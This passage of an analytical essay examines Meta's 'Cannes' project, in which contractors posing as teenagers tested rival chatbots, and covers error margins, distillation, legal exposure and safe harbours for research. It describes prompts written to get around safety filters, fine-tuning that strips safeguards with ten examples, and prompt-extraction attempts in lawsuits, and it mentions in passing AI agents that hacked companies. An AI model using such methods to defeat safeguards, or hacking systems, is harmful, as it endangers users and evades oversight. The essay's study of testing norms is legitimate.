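Here p is the measured rate written as a fraction, and n is the number of replies. The square root gives the typical size of the chance error, and in about 95 per cent of samples the measured rate is off from the true rate by no more than 1.96 times that amount. For 239 replies and a rate of 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 239 gives about 0.00105, and the square root of that is about 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. The margin is widest at a rate of 50 per cent, and at 10 per cent the same 239 replies would give a margin of 3.8 points.

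| Replies per chatbot | Where the number comes from | Margin on one chatbot's rate | Margin on the gap between two chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 239 | Sex and romance prompts in the spreadsheet WIRED read | 6.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 3,748 | The whole of that spreadsheet | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 15,000 | A third of the 45,000 prompts in the August 2025 round | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

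The first two rows assume that each chatbot received every prompt in the spreadsheet. The last row assumes that Covalen split the 45,000 prompts evenly among the three chatbots, though nobody has reported that it did. The final column matters most for comparing chatbots, because both refusal rates have some error. If ChatGPT refused 50 per cent of the 239 prompts and Gemini refused 56 per cent, the two could still be equally strict. With 15,000 replies each, a six-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

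A large sample also helps find rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 prompts, a set of 239 prompts would most likely produce none, while 15,000 would produce about 15. A project the size of Cannes would be more useful to a company that wanted to find the worst replies, for whatever reason, than to one that only wanted to know which chatbot was strictest.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

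The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but the Cannes prompts probably weren't. Messages from a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old about hiding an eating disorder will often get much the same reply, so the second adds little information.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT shows how much this can matter. It found that 53 per cent of 1,200 responses were harmful, and the formula gives a margin of about 2.8 points, but the responses came from only 60 prompts. If ChatGPT had answered each prompt the same way every time, the test would effectively have had 60 results, with a margin of about 13 points. The real margin is probably somewhere in between, because chatbots vary their answers.

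Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of similar prompts in each group and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If the 15,000 prompts sent to one chatbot were 300 basic scenarios with 50 variations each, and r were 0.2, the effective sample would shrink to about 1,400 and the margin of error would grow from 0.8 to 2.6 points. These inputs are invented, but contractors who write thousands of prompts on a handful of subjects are bound to repeat themselves.

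Changes to the chatbots cause a different problem, which more prompts can't fix. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company. Cannes was still active on 21 April. If one version refused 60 per cent of prompts and the next refused 80 per cent, an average of 70 per cent would describe neither. The outlets mention prompts and replies in the spreadsheets but no record of model versions. If the rows are dated, that might be enough to work out the versions.

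Meta also can't tell from the data how often real teenagers get bad answers, because it chose the questions itself. Only OpenAI knows how many 14-year-olds ask ChatGPT about hiding an eating disorder. The 0.02 per cent that Meta gave for sexual content in 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025) covered the responses that under-18s actually received, and Cannes could not have produced a matching figure for a rival. Comparing a failure rate from Cannes with that 0.02 per cent would make Meta look far better than the evidence supports.

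### Improving Meta's own answers

Meta could use the answers to make its own chatbot safer, which is the use that best matches its public defence. For example, someone at Meta might see that Gemini asked a child who was being abused whether they were safe and offered a helpline, while Meta AI did neither. If a specialist confirmed that Gemini's approach was sound, Meta could change the rules for Meta AI and test it again.

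To improve Meta AI's safety, Meta would need the full text of the replies and Meta AI's answers to the same prompts. Precision would matter less, since a safety team might learn more from twenty good replies to a disclosure of abuse than from a refusal rate accurate to one percentage point. The reported prompts in French and Spanish fit this purpose well, because fixing Meta AI only in English would leave many of its users unprotected. The guidelines fit less well, because they called for prompts that would push chatbots into bad answers, and Meta could learn only what to avoid from a bad ChatGPT answer. Still, a team might want to know which of ChatGPT's safeguards withstood such prompts before copying them.

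Teenagers who use Meta AI would gain, and so would Meta, since a safer assistant is easier to defend to parents.

The most convincing proof of Meta's account would be a change request for Meta AI that refers to particular Cannes prompts, along with test results from before and after the change. Large software companies usually keep such records. Meta could release one with the prompts blacked out. Its decision not to is mildly disappointing for anyone inclined to believe its account, though companies under investigation rarely volunteer internal documents.

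### Training Meta's models

The technical name for what one former contractor suspected is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company collects a set of prompts and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher.
2. It stores each prompt together with the teacher's reply, and usually throws out the poor ones.
3. It shows its own model, the student, each prompt and adjusts the student's internal numbers so that the teacher's reply becomes a more likely response.
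4. After enough examples, the student answers in a similar way, including on prompts that were not in the set.

A spreadsheet with a column of prompts and a column of replies is already in the right format for the third step. That doesn't show Meta took that step, because almost any benchmark produces the same two columns.

The modest size of Cannes doesn't rule out training either, because a few examples can be enough to change how a model handles dangerous requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made Llama models substantially safer by adding a few hundred examples of safe replies, about 3 per cent of the training data. With too many such examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's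 GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

Those experiments used older models, and today's may respond differently. But 300 good replies would be less than 1 per cent of the August 2025 round, so Meta could have collected enough in Cannes to change how Meta AI talks to teenagers in crisis.

Meta could not have copied ChatGPT's general abilities this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 350 times the number of prompts in the big Cannes round. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges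 to DeepSeek, though, so a competitor may call a campaign distillation even if it involves far fewer than a million exchanges.

The subject of the messages is a better guide to their purpose than the number. Anthropic said that the Chinese companies wanted skills such as reasoning and coding. Thousands of messages about self-harm and eating disorders would not teach a model to reason or code. A company that wanted text from ChatGPT in bulk would also be unlikely to pay hundreds of people to paste it into spreadsheets by hand when software could collect it much faster.

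If Meta did train on the replies, it would have a cheaper way to make its chatbot safer, which might also benefit teenagers who use Meta AI. OpenAI and Google would lose part of their investment in getting those replies right. An inventory of Meta's training data that listed the Cannes files would prove that the training took place. Proving that it didn't is much harder, because an outsider would need access to the complete inventory and a reason to trust it.

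### What Meta's denial leaves open

Read literally, Meta's denial that it uses competitor benchmarking to train its models still allows several uses that would change how Meta AI behaves:

- **Writing rules.** Staff could read the rivals' replies and then tell Meta AI, in its standing instructions, to offer a helpline whenever a young user mentions self-harm.
- **Setting thresholds.** Safety filters often give each message a risk score and step in above a chosen level. If Gemini stepped in at milder messages than Meta AI did, Meta could lower its level without training anything.
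- **Choosing what to fix.** Meta could put its engineers to work on the subjects where Meta AI came out worst.
- **Reusing the prompts.** Covalen's workers wrote the prompts, so Meta could train on them with answers written by its own staff and still say it had used nothing of its rivals'.

The first of these could lead to the kind of training Meta denies doing. Suppose a Meta employee turns a good Gemini reply into a written rule, contractors write 500 sample answers that follow the rule, and Meta trains on those. Meta AI would then behave more like Gemini, even though the training data contained none of Gemini's sentences. Google's contractors did something similar when they rewrote Bard's replies to match or beat ChatGPT's. Meta hasn't said whether its denial of using "competitor benchmarking to train" covers training on answers written this way.

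Meta could also use the answers to either loosen or tighten its thresholds. If a comparison showed Meta AI refusing more than ChatGPT, a product manager might relax Meta AI's threshold, as reportedly happened after the Defcon contest in 2023. The records that would show whether and how the thresholds moved include the history of changes to Meta AI's instructions, with the reasons for each change, and the minutes of whatever meeting set the filter's level.

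### Compliance and legal defence

If the "compliance" in Covalen's document meant obeying laws on child safety, Meta would mostly need results for Meta AI. The Next Web mentions two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, that put pressure on companies over the risks their systems pose to minors. A company that has to assess its own risks might compare itself with competitors, but it could hardly satisfy a regulator with results for ChatGPT alone. The FTC's inquiry into chatbots and children also asked each company about its own products.

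A legal defence would need more careful records than product work. Lawyers would want a list of prompts fixed in advance, a date and an account age for every reply, and a scoring rule that Meta had not changed after seeing the results. Otherwise an opponent could argue that Meta had reworded its prompts until ChatGPT failed. The shared password on the Cannes accounts would make it harder to show who typed each prompt.

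How much such evidence would help Meta depends on the accusation. New Mexico argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. Proof that ChatGPT was just as bad wouldn't rebut that claim, because it wouldn't make Meta's statements true. The evidence could help more in a dispute over whether Meta's safeguards were reasonable by industry standards, or against a critic who had called Meta uniquely bad.

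It could also backfire. If Gemini had handled most of the prompts well, the spreadsheets would be evidence that a safer assistant was possible and that Meta knew it. In New Mexico, an expert witness has already cited Meta's tests of its own chatbots against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised against Cannes, or insisted on running it through the legal department so that the results would be more likely to stay confidential. Cannes relied on an outsourcing firm with hundreds of contractors and a widely shared spreadsheet, so it doesn't look like a project that lawyers designed.

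Meta would benefit most from this use. Teenagers would benefit only indirectly, if a law forced Meta to act on what it found. A written request from Meta's lawyers or policy staff would prove this use, as would a regulatory submission containing Cannes results. The request might never become public, because courts often protect communications between a company and its lawyers.

### Lobbying, marketing and the press

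A campaign against rivals would need the least data of all, because one alarming reply to a supposed 13-year-old is enough for a headline, and a journalist or a senator can use it without statistics. A project like Cannes would supply many such replies. If ChatGPT had failed only 1 per cent of 15,000 prompts, Meta would have had 150 bad answers to choose from and could have left out the other 14,850.

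*Meta Runs a a Fake-Teen Sting Operation on Rival Chatbots* (exploringchatgpt) lists hearings, lawsuits, regulatory comments and talks with parents as places where the spreadsheets might appear. All are plausible. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that after Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in its August 2026 settlement with the states, it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. Examples of competitors failing children would strengthen that appeal.

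They would also fit an argument Meta already makes against banning teenagers from social media. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta’s Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026), published by a group critical of large technology companies, describes how Meta uses parenting influencers and paid parent groups to promote its safety tools abroad. At an "Instagram Safety Camp" in Sydney in July 2025, Meta's head of child safety told influencers he worried about pushing teenagers into less safe places. A Meta spokesperson later said bans push teenagers to "less safe, unregulated sites". Meta says it clearly discloses its paid partnerships. The campaign was about social media and praised Meta's own products, and nothing in the report links it to chatbots. But Meta could use evidence that rival chatbots are less safe to support its claim that the alternatives are worse.

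Meta would gain most from this use, but the public could gain too if the failures were real and the publicity made OpenAI or Character.AI fix them. A slide deck for lobbyists, a briefing sent to a reporter or an email to a public relations firm would prove this use if it quoted replies from the spreadsheets. No such document has surfaced, although news about ChatGPT and teenagers gave Meta plenty of chances to publicize the replies between August 2025 and WIRED's article.

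### What a rival's failures are worth in court

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt young users and that the company had misled the public about its safety. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Part of the case concerns AI agents that hacked other companies, which is unrelated to the Cannes tests.

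The penalties at stake are large enough to make evidence valuable. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. At the base rate of $10,000, the 75,000 violations that the New Mexico jury counted against Meta would cost $750 million.

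The New Mexico case against Meta is also the model for the states suing OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of an article from the newsletter Platformer, explains that the suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. Meta knows from its own case how damaging such evidence can be, because in August 2026 a judge in New Mexico added $567 million in further relief to the jury's $375 million, bringing the total cost to $942 million.

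In a lawsuit filed on 1 June 2026, Florida used tests with invented teenagers to argue that ChatGPT was dangerous for adolescents. The state cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test and the work of two psychiatrists, Andrew Clark and Nina Vasan. Clark found that 90 per cent of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom. But his percentages, as Florida presents them, cover several chatbots including ChatGPT, and the state doesn't name the chatbot in Vasan's example. Thousands of dated replies from ChatGPT to accounts registered to minors would have been more relevant evidence.

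Old replies may become more useful with time. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026, and Fortune noted that all of the states' allegations may date from before then. Nobody can now open an account and see how ChatGPT responded to a 14-year-old in August 2025, but Meta's spreadsheets may hold one of the larger outside records of it. OpenAI presumably has its own logs, which the states can demand directly, so Meta's copy would have been most useful to someone deciding whether to bring a case.

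There were many such people. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by mid-June 2026, and Platformer put the number of states investigating the company at 42 by October. Kentucky has sued Character.AI and is seeking civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. No source suggests that Meta gave Cannes data to any of these states. The tests Florida cited in its section on teenagers came from published research and news reports. The lawsuits show that proof of a rival's failures is valuable, but they came too late to show that anyone at Meta had that value in mind in 2025.

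### Onavo and the campaign against TikTok

Meta has previously used a product marketed as protection to study its competitors, and it has paid for a campaign that presented a competitor as a danger to children.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought the analytics company Onavo in October 2013. Onavo's app, Onavo Protect, was a virtual private network, which sends a phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection. Facebook advertised it with the line "Keep it secret. Keep it safe", according to the ACCC, Australia's consumer and competition regulator. Australians installed it more than 270,000 times between February 2016 and October 2017. The app recorded which other apps they opened and how long they spent in each, and Onavo passed this to Facebook in anonymised and combined form. The app store listings didn't mention that the data also served as a "business intelligence tool".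 The ACCC later announced that an Australian court had ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$10 million each for conduct liable to mislead the public. The court dismissed the case against Meta itself after settlement negotiations.

In a US antitrust complaint, the FTC (2021) alleged that Facebook used Onavo data to produce "Early Bird" reports for executives on apps that were growing unusually fast, and to pick out companies to buy, including WhatsApp and tbh, a polling app popular with teenagers. According to a slide from December 2013, staff should use their new view of popular apps to help with "strategic acquisitions". The FTC lost the case in November 2025, when a judge found that it had not shown that Meta held a monopoly, but that ruling doesn't mean the reports never existed.

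Meta used Onavo to turn a stream of data about competitors into regular reports for its leaders. The app also served two purposes, since it did encrypt people's traffic. But Onavo misled the people whose data it took, while no teenager's data went into Cannes. Collecting data on which apps people used, as Onavo did, is also straightforward market research, whereas a chatbot's reply to a child in crisis has an obvious safety use.

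The TikTok campaign is closer in subject. *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), a Washington Post report from March 2022 carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes internal emails from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Meta was paying. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers and urged its partners to tie TikTok to dangerous teenage trends. One employee's dream headline ended "how TikTok has become the most harmful social media space for kids". Another email described TikTok as "the real threat" and Meta as "the current punching bag".

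Some of the material Targeted Victory spread was untrue, including stories about a "Slap a Teacher" challenge on TikTok. No such challenge existed there, and the rumour had started on Facebook. The firm also raised reasonable concerns about TikTok's ownership and data handling. Meta confirmed it had hired the firm, and its spokesman Andy Stone said all platforms "should face a level of scrutiny consistent with their growing success". The quoted emails came from the consultants, so they don't show how much of the detail Meta's staff had approved.

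Fortune's *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022) reports that Facebook also hired a public relations firm in 2011 to plant stories attacking Google's privacy practices, and another in 2018 to research its critics, including the investor George Soros. Three such episodes in about eleven years amount to a habit, and they make it reasonable to ask whether somebody at Meta saw Cannes as a source of material to use against rivals.

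They don't prove anything about Cannes, though. Different people may have ordered it, for different reasons, and a company that has attacked rivals over child safety can still have a safety team doing honest work. The TikTok case is even weak evidence that Cannes wasn't meant for a similar campaign. Targeted Victory ran a national campaign on local news clips and a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips". If Meta had wanted to do the same to ChatGPT, it could have had the firm collect the published tests and the news stories about lawsuits, at a fraction of the cost of hundreds of contractors. Emails about planting stories exposed the TikTok campaign, and nobody has produced anything like them for Cannes.

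## Did the testing need the rivals' permission?

Meta did not ask OpenAI, Google or Character.AI for permission before its contractors tested their chatbots. OpenAI's published rules have banned uninvited safety testing since October 2025, two months after the biggest known Cannes round. Google's and Character.AI's rules seem less direct. Breaking a company's rules is not necessarily illegal. If every tester needed permission, companies could refuse the tests most likely to embarrass them.

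### How the rivals replied

Only Character.AI accused Meta of breaking its rules. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the testing broke the company's terms of service and violated "the characters and worlds our community has created", according to The Next Web. The second accusation sounds more like a complaint on behalf of users than a legal claim.

OpenAI said it was looking into the issue and declined to comment further. Google said it had not approved the testing and did not know its purpose. The Decoder adds that Google couldn't tell from the available information whether the tests had broken its terms. That caution is reasonable, since the accounts used throwaway addresses and invented names, and Google may not have known which conversations to look at.

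None of the three appears to have sued Meta or announced a penalty since. OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in the autumn of 2026 but didn't mention Cannes as a reason.

### OpenAI's rules, before and after August 2025

A company's terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. OpenAI's terms require users to follow its separate usage policies, which contain the best-known rule in this dispute.

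The Next Web and Ticong both reported that OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing. That was correct when they wrote it, but it may not have been in August 2025, because the phrase appears in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October. Older wording, which the website WiredWhite appears to reproduce, told users not to get around OpenAI's safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work or it was related to research that followed OpenAI's policy. If that wording was still in force in August, the rules allowed some unsolicited research. Meta would still have struggled to use the exception, since little about Cannes suggests that anyone was trying to follow OpenAI's research policy.

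| In force from | What OpenAI's rules said | What was happening with Cannes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | No bypassing safety measures, no using answers to develop competing models | Contractors finished the big round in August 2025 |
| 29 October 2025 | No "unsolicited safety testing", no circumventing safeguards | The project was still active the following April |
| 1 January 2026 | Accurate details at registration, no sharing of login details, and the two December 2024 bans again | The project was still active in April |
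| 20 November 2026 | The October 2025 bans remain, evaluation and benchmarking are allowed within limits, and the ban on training rivals' models is more detailed | WIRED had reported on the project almost five months earlier |

The first row relies on a copy of the terms that OpenAI adopted in December 2024. Whether the testing broke those terms depends largely on what counts as bypassing a safety measure. A tester who poses as a 14-year-old, asks ChatGPT how to hide an eating disorder and gets an answer hasn't bypassed anything, because the safeguard didn't work. Someone who rewords the question five times until ChatGPT answers has a much weaker defence. The Cannes guidelines called for prompts that would draw out answers the chatbots should block, and 爱范儿 describes some of the prompts as traps for getting around safety filters. That makes a breach likely for at least part of the August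 round, though proving it would require the actual conversations.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone opening an account to provide "accurate and complete information". An adult tester who registers as a 14-year-old breaks this rule, whatever they then ask the chatbot. The terms also forbid users to share their login details. WIRED saw a spreadsheet of accounts with the same password. If several testers used the same account, they broke that rule too.

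OpenAI's October 2025 policy also bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". At least 239 of the prompts that WIRED read concerned sex or romance, but the coverage doesn't show how many of them were role-play, or whether contractors sent them to ChatGPT after the ban took effect.

### Training, benchmarking and the November 2026 changes

OpenAI lets users own the answers they receive but forbids them to use those answers to develop competing models. Whether Meta broke this rule depends on what it did with the spreadsheets. Meta denies using them for training, and if that is true in the ordinary sense of the word, it probably kept to the rule. A stricter reading might count writing a model's safety instructions or deciding which faults to fix as part of developing it, and Meta's denial doesn't cover those.

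The newest version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), closes much of this gap. It forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or their answers to prepare training examples, scoring guides or rankings for a substitute model. The ban covers work done for someone else, even if the company doing it never trains the model itself. It also covers answers collected in an evaluation and later used for training. If Covalen collected ChatGPT's replies today and Meta turned them into a scoring guide for training Meta AI, both companies would risk violating the policy.

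But the same policy now says that customers may use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as they respect the limits on training. This is close to Meta's description of Cannes. The policy still bans unsolicited safety testing a few paragraphs higher, so it's unclear whether the project would now be allowed. OpenAI defines neither term. The most natural reading is that a company may measure how well ChatGPT writes code or answers history questions, but needs an invitation before trying to make it say something dangerous. Another lawyer could argue that benchmarking includes safety tests.

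OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the training section as a clarification of existing restrictions. That would help OpenAI argue that the older, shorter rule meant the same thing. But a court would normally judge Cannes by the terms in force at the time, not by wording published after the project became public.

### Google's and Character.AI's rules

It is harder to say which of Google's rules the testers broke. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies as they stood in November 2025. It found that Google's terms were scattered, and that Google had a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI rather than a clearly labelled one for Gemini. As the paper summarises it, that policy forbids users to impersonate someone or create a fake persona to attribute content falsely or mislead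 others.

Google's rule on fake personas seems to be aimed at people who use Gemini to deceive other people, for instance by publishing a made-up quotation from a politician. An invented 13-year-old sounds like a fake persona, but in Cannes the persona existed only in a conversation with Gemini, and only Google was deceived, about a customer's age. Google's ban on getting around its safety filters, which The Next Web mentions, fits the project better, though it raises the same question as OpenAI's ban about what counts as getting around a safeguard.

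Google's policy, at least in its December 2024 version, also let the company make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. That may be why Google said it didn't know the purpose of the tests. It could excuse a university for sending Gemini a prompt but not excuse a competitor for sending the same one.

Character.AI bans misrepresented personas and attempts to evade technical measures, according to Ticong. The first rule presumably covers lying to the company about who is behind an account, since users come to Character.AI to pretend. If so, the testers broke it, and Character.AI's accusation looks sound. The company's ban on harmful or exploitative content, which The Next Web also lists, could apply to some of the sexual prompts.

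Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers often have to guess what a company's terms allow, partly because the terms are both specific and vague and partly because companies change them at irregular intervals. This is some excuse for a PhD student, but a weaker one for Meta, which has a large legal department and writes terms like these itself.

### What a breach of contract could lead to

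The usual penalty is losing the account, which would matter little to someone with a spreadsheet of spare accounts. OpenAI could also claim damages, but it would have to show what it lost. Answering a few tens of thousands of messages costs very little, and a company can't easily claim compensation for learning that its chatbot gives bad advice. A court order to stop the testing would have been more useful, but only while the testing was going on.

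It also isn't clear whom OpenAI would sue. The person who accepted the terms was a contractor using an invented name. OpenAI could argue that the contractor acted for Covalen and Meta, or that Meta induced the breach. OpenAI's terms say that anyone who opens an account for another person or organisation must have the authority to accept the terms on its behalf. Some of the workers reportedly kept asking one another whether they would get into trouble. On this point their worry had some basis, because they were the ones who clicked "agree", even if OpenAI would gain nothing by pursuing them.

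OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to users who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and Covalen is based in Dublin. These terms contain the same bans. They send an ordinary user's disputes to local courts under local law, but an addendum for commercial use sends claims to San Francisco under Californian law. Paid testing for a technology company is very likely commercial use.

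Under OpenAI's standard terms outside Europe, most disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If OpenAI brought a claim in arbitration, the public might not hear about it, so the lack of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that OpenAI let the matter drop.

### Did anyone break the law?

Based on the public facts, the testing probably didn't need the rivals' permission. A user who lies about their age breaks a contract, but prosecutors don't normally treat that as hacking. When the US Department of Justice revised its policy on computer crime in 2022, it said that breaking a website's terms was not enough on its own for a charge. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is similar to creating the Cannes accounts.

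The two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED considered a more serious possibility, and found neither solicitation of child sexual abuse material nor illegal obscenity. Theirs is the only outside legal opinion in the coverage, and it doesn't address contracts or trade secrets. No outlet reports which country's law the lawyers applied, which matters because the contractor's offices are in Ireland.

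Trade-secret law gives OpenAI and Google another possible claim, because the false birth dates were a misrepresentation. But OpenAI's terms assign ownership of each answer to the user and state that other users may receive similar ones, which makes it even harder to argue that the replies were secret.

The best counterargument is that collecting many replies could amount to taking a secret even if collecting one does not. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court held in 2020 that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a website could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Google might say that thousands of Gemini's replies together reveal what triggers its filters, which no single reply does. That argument would probably fail against Cannes, because the defendants in *Compulife* used software to take millions of quotes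 and ended up with a usable copy of part of the database. The Cannes testers worked by hand and collected replies that ChatGPT and Gemini generated on the spot.

Two lawsuits from 2025 show what a stronger claim would look like. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, sued two competitors, Pathway Medical in February and Doximity in June. OpenEvidence alleged that people at both companies posed as medical professionals to get access, then typed prompts meant to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence considers trade secrets. Filing the lawsuits did not settle whether such instructions legally qualify as trade secrets.

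In Cannes, as in these cases, a competitor's workers lied about who they were. But OpenEvidence complained about an attempt to extract instructions that users weren't supposed to see, and nobody has reported that Covalen's workers tried this. They collected the sort of answers a real 14-year-old would have received. If the unpublished spreadsheets include a prompt for ChatGPT to reveal its instructions, OpenAI's position would be much stronger.

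### Why permission is a bad general rule

Some of the most useful chatbot tests would never have happened if the testers had needed the company's permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate opened accounts as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media tested Meta AI in much the same way. When the Center and CNN tested ten chatbots in March 2026, OpenAI already banned unsolicited safety testing. Read literally, the ban covered their tests of ChatGPT as much as Cannes.

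Stanford HAI reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It contrasts this with computer security, where norms for reporting flaws are well established. A researcher who depends on one account for months of work has a strong reason to avoid annoying the company that can close it.

OpenAI's record makes its ban look worse. In August 2025, its communications chief defended the company's tests of Claude by saying that evaluating other companies' systems was industry standard. Less than three months later, OpenAI's policy banned uninvited safety testing of its systems by outsiders. Anthropic had at least said that it would keep access open for safety evaluations.

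Still, there are decent reasons to want some notice. OpenAI says it reports apparent child sexual abuse material and other such conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for these reports. A convincing conversation with an invented victim could therefore waste the time of people looking for real ones. No outlet reports that this happened in Cannes, but the risk was foreseeable, because hundreds of people were writing as children, including abused children. A tester could reduce the risk by giving the company an emergency contact without revealing which accounts were fake.

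### Safe harbours and what they ask in return

Researchers have proposed safe harbours to allow uninvited testing within limits. Companies would make a legal promise not to sue testers and a technical one not to close their accounts, because protection from lawsuits is of little use to a researcher who can't log in.

By 2026 parts of this existed, but only at companies that had volunteered. CyberScoop reported that companies joining HackerOne's scheme for AI research can display a banner on their profile. These companies promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised research.

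In March 2026, while Cannes was still running, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for reports of safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws. The programme concentrates on misuse and risks that could cause tangible harm, so a bad answer to a teenager about dieting might not have qualified. But from then on, someone at Meta who found a dangerous answer from ChatGPT had an obvious place to report it.

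HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the text that companies can adopt, shows what a tester has to do in return. A company that adopts it waives the parts of its terms that would get in the way and agrees not to sue, even over bypassed safeguards. In exchange:

- the tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- the tester must report the research to the company whose system it concerns;
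- the findings must serve mainly to make that system, or the people who use it, safer.

The second condition is the core of coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling a system's maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it before anyone publishes it. Meta didn't meet this condition, because OpenAI, Google and Character.AI didn't know about the tests.

Meta would also fail the third condition, unless it used the results in a way that nobody has reported. HackerOne's definition for AI research, unlike its definition for security research, mentions only the tested system and its users, so using the results to make Meta AI safer would not count.

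Being a competitor doesn't by itself disqualify a tester. HackerOne's examples of conduct that may be inconsistent with good faith include reverse engineering, training on or otherwise duplicating a system to create a competing product. Meta denies training on the replies, and comparing chatbots doesn't duplicate them. So a competitor could qualify if it reported what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, testing each other's systems by agreement and publishing the results.

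Reporting the results to the rivals would also have done little harm to the research. Meta could have finished a round in August, sent each rival its chatbot's worst answers in September and opened new accounts for the next round. The rivals would have known that somebody was testing them, which might have affected later results, but they could also have fixed the faults found in the first round. Meta would mainly have lost the commercial advantage of knowing about faults that its competitors were unaware of.

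### Would Meta accept the same treatment?

If OpenAI hired several hundred people to open Instagram accounts as 13-year-olds, send Meta AI 45,000 prompts about suicide, sex and drugs, and keep the answers, it would break Meta's rules. Facebook's terms require people to use their everyday name, give accurate information and have only one account of their own. Instagram's terms also require accurate information.

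In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, alleging that the company had created more than 38,000 fake Facebook accounts and used them to collect information from more than 600,000 people's profiles. Meta treated the fake accounts and the data collection as separate breaches of its terms.

The comparison with Voyager Labs is unfair to Meta in one important way, because the people whose profiles Voyager allegedly copied had a privacy interest that a chatbot doesn't have. Meta could consistently object to fake accounts that spy on its users while defending fake accounts that only talk to software. But its terms don't make that distinction, and neither do OpenAI's registration rules.

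A closer comparison is how Meta reacted when outsiders tested its chatbots from teenage accounts. It called The Wall Street Journal's conversations manufactured, but it changed Meta AI in response, and there is no report that it sued the newspaper or Common Sense Media. That counts somewhat in Meta's favor. But both organizations told Meta what they had found before they published, and Meta didn't give its rivals that notice.

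Meta could settle the question of reciprocity by promising in writing to let competitors test Meta AI from fake teenage accounts, without suing them or closing the accounts, as long as they reported the dangerous answers to Meta. Meta would then be in a much better position to tell OpenAI that Cannes was normal.
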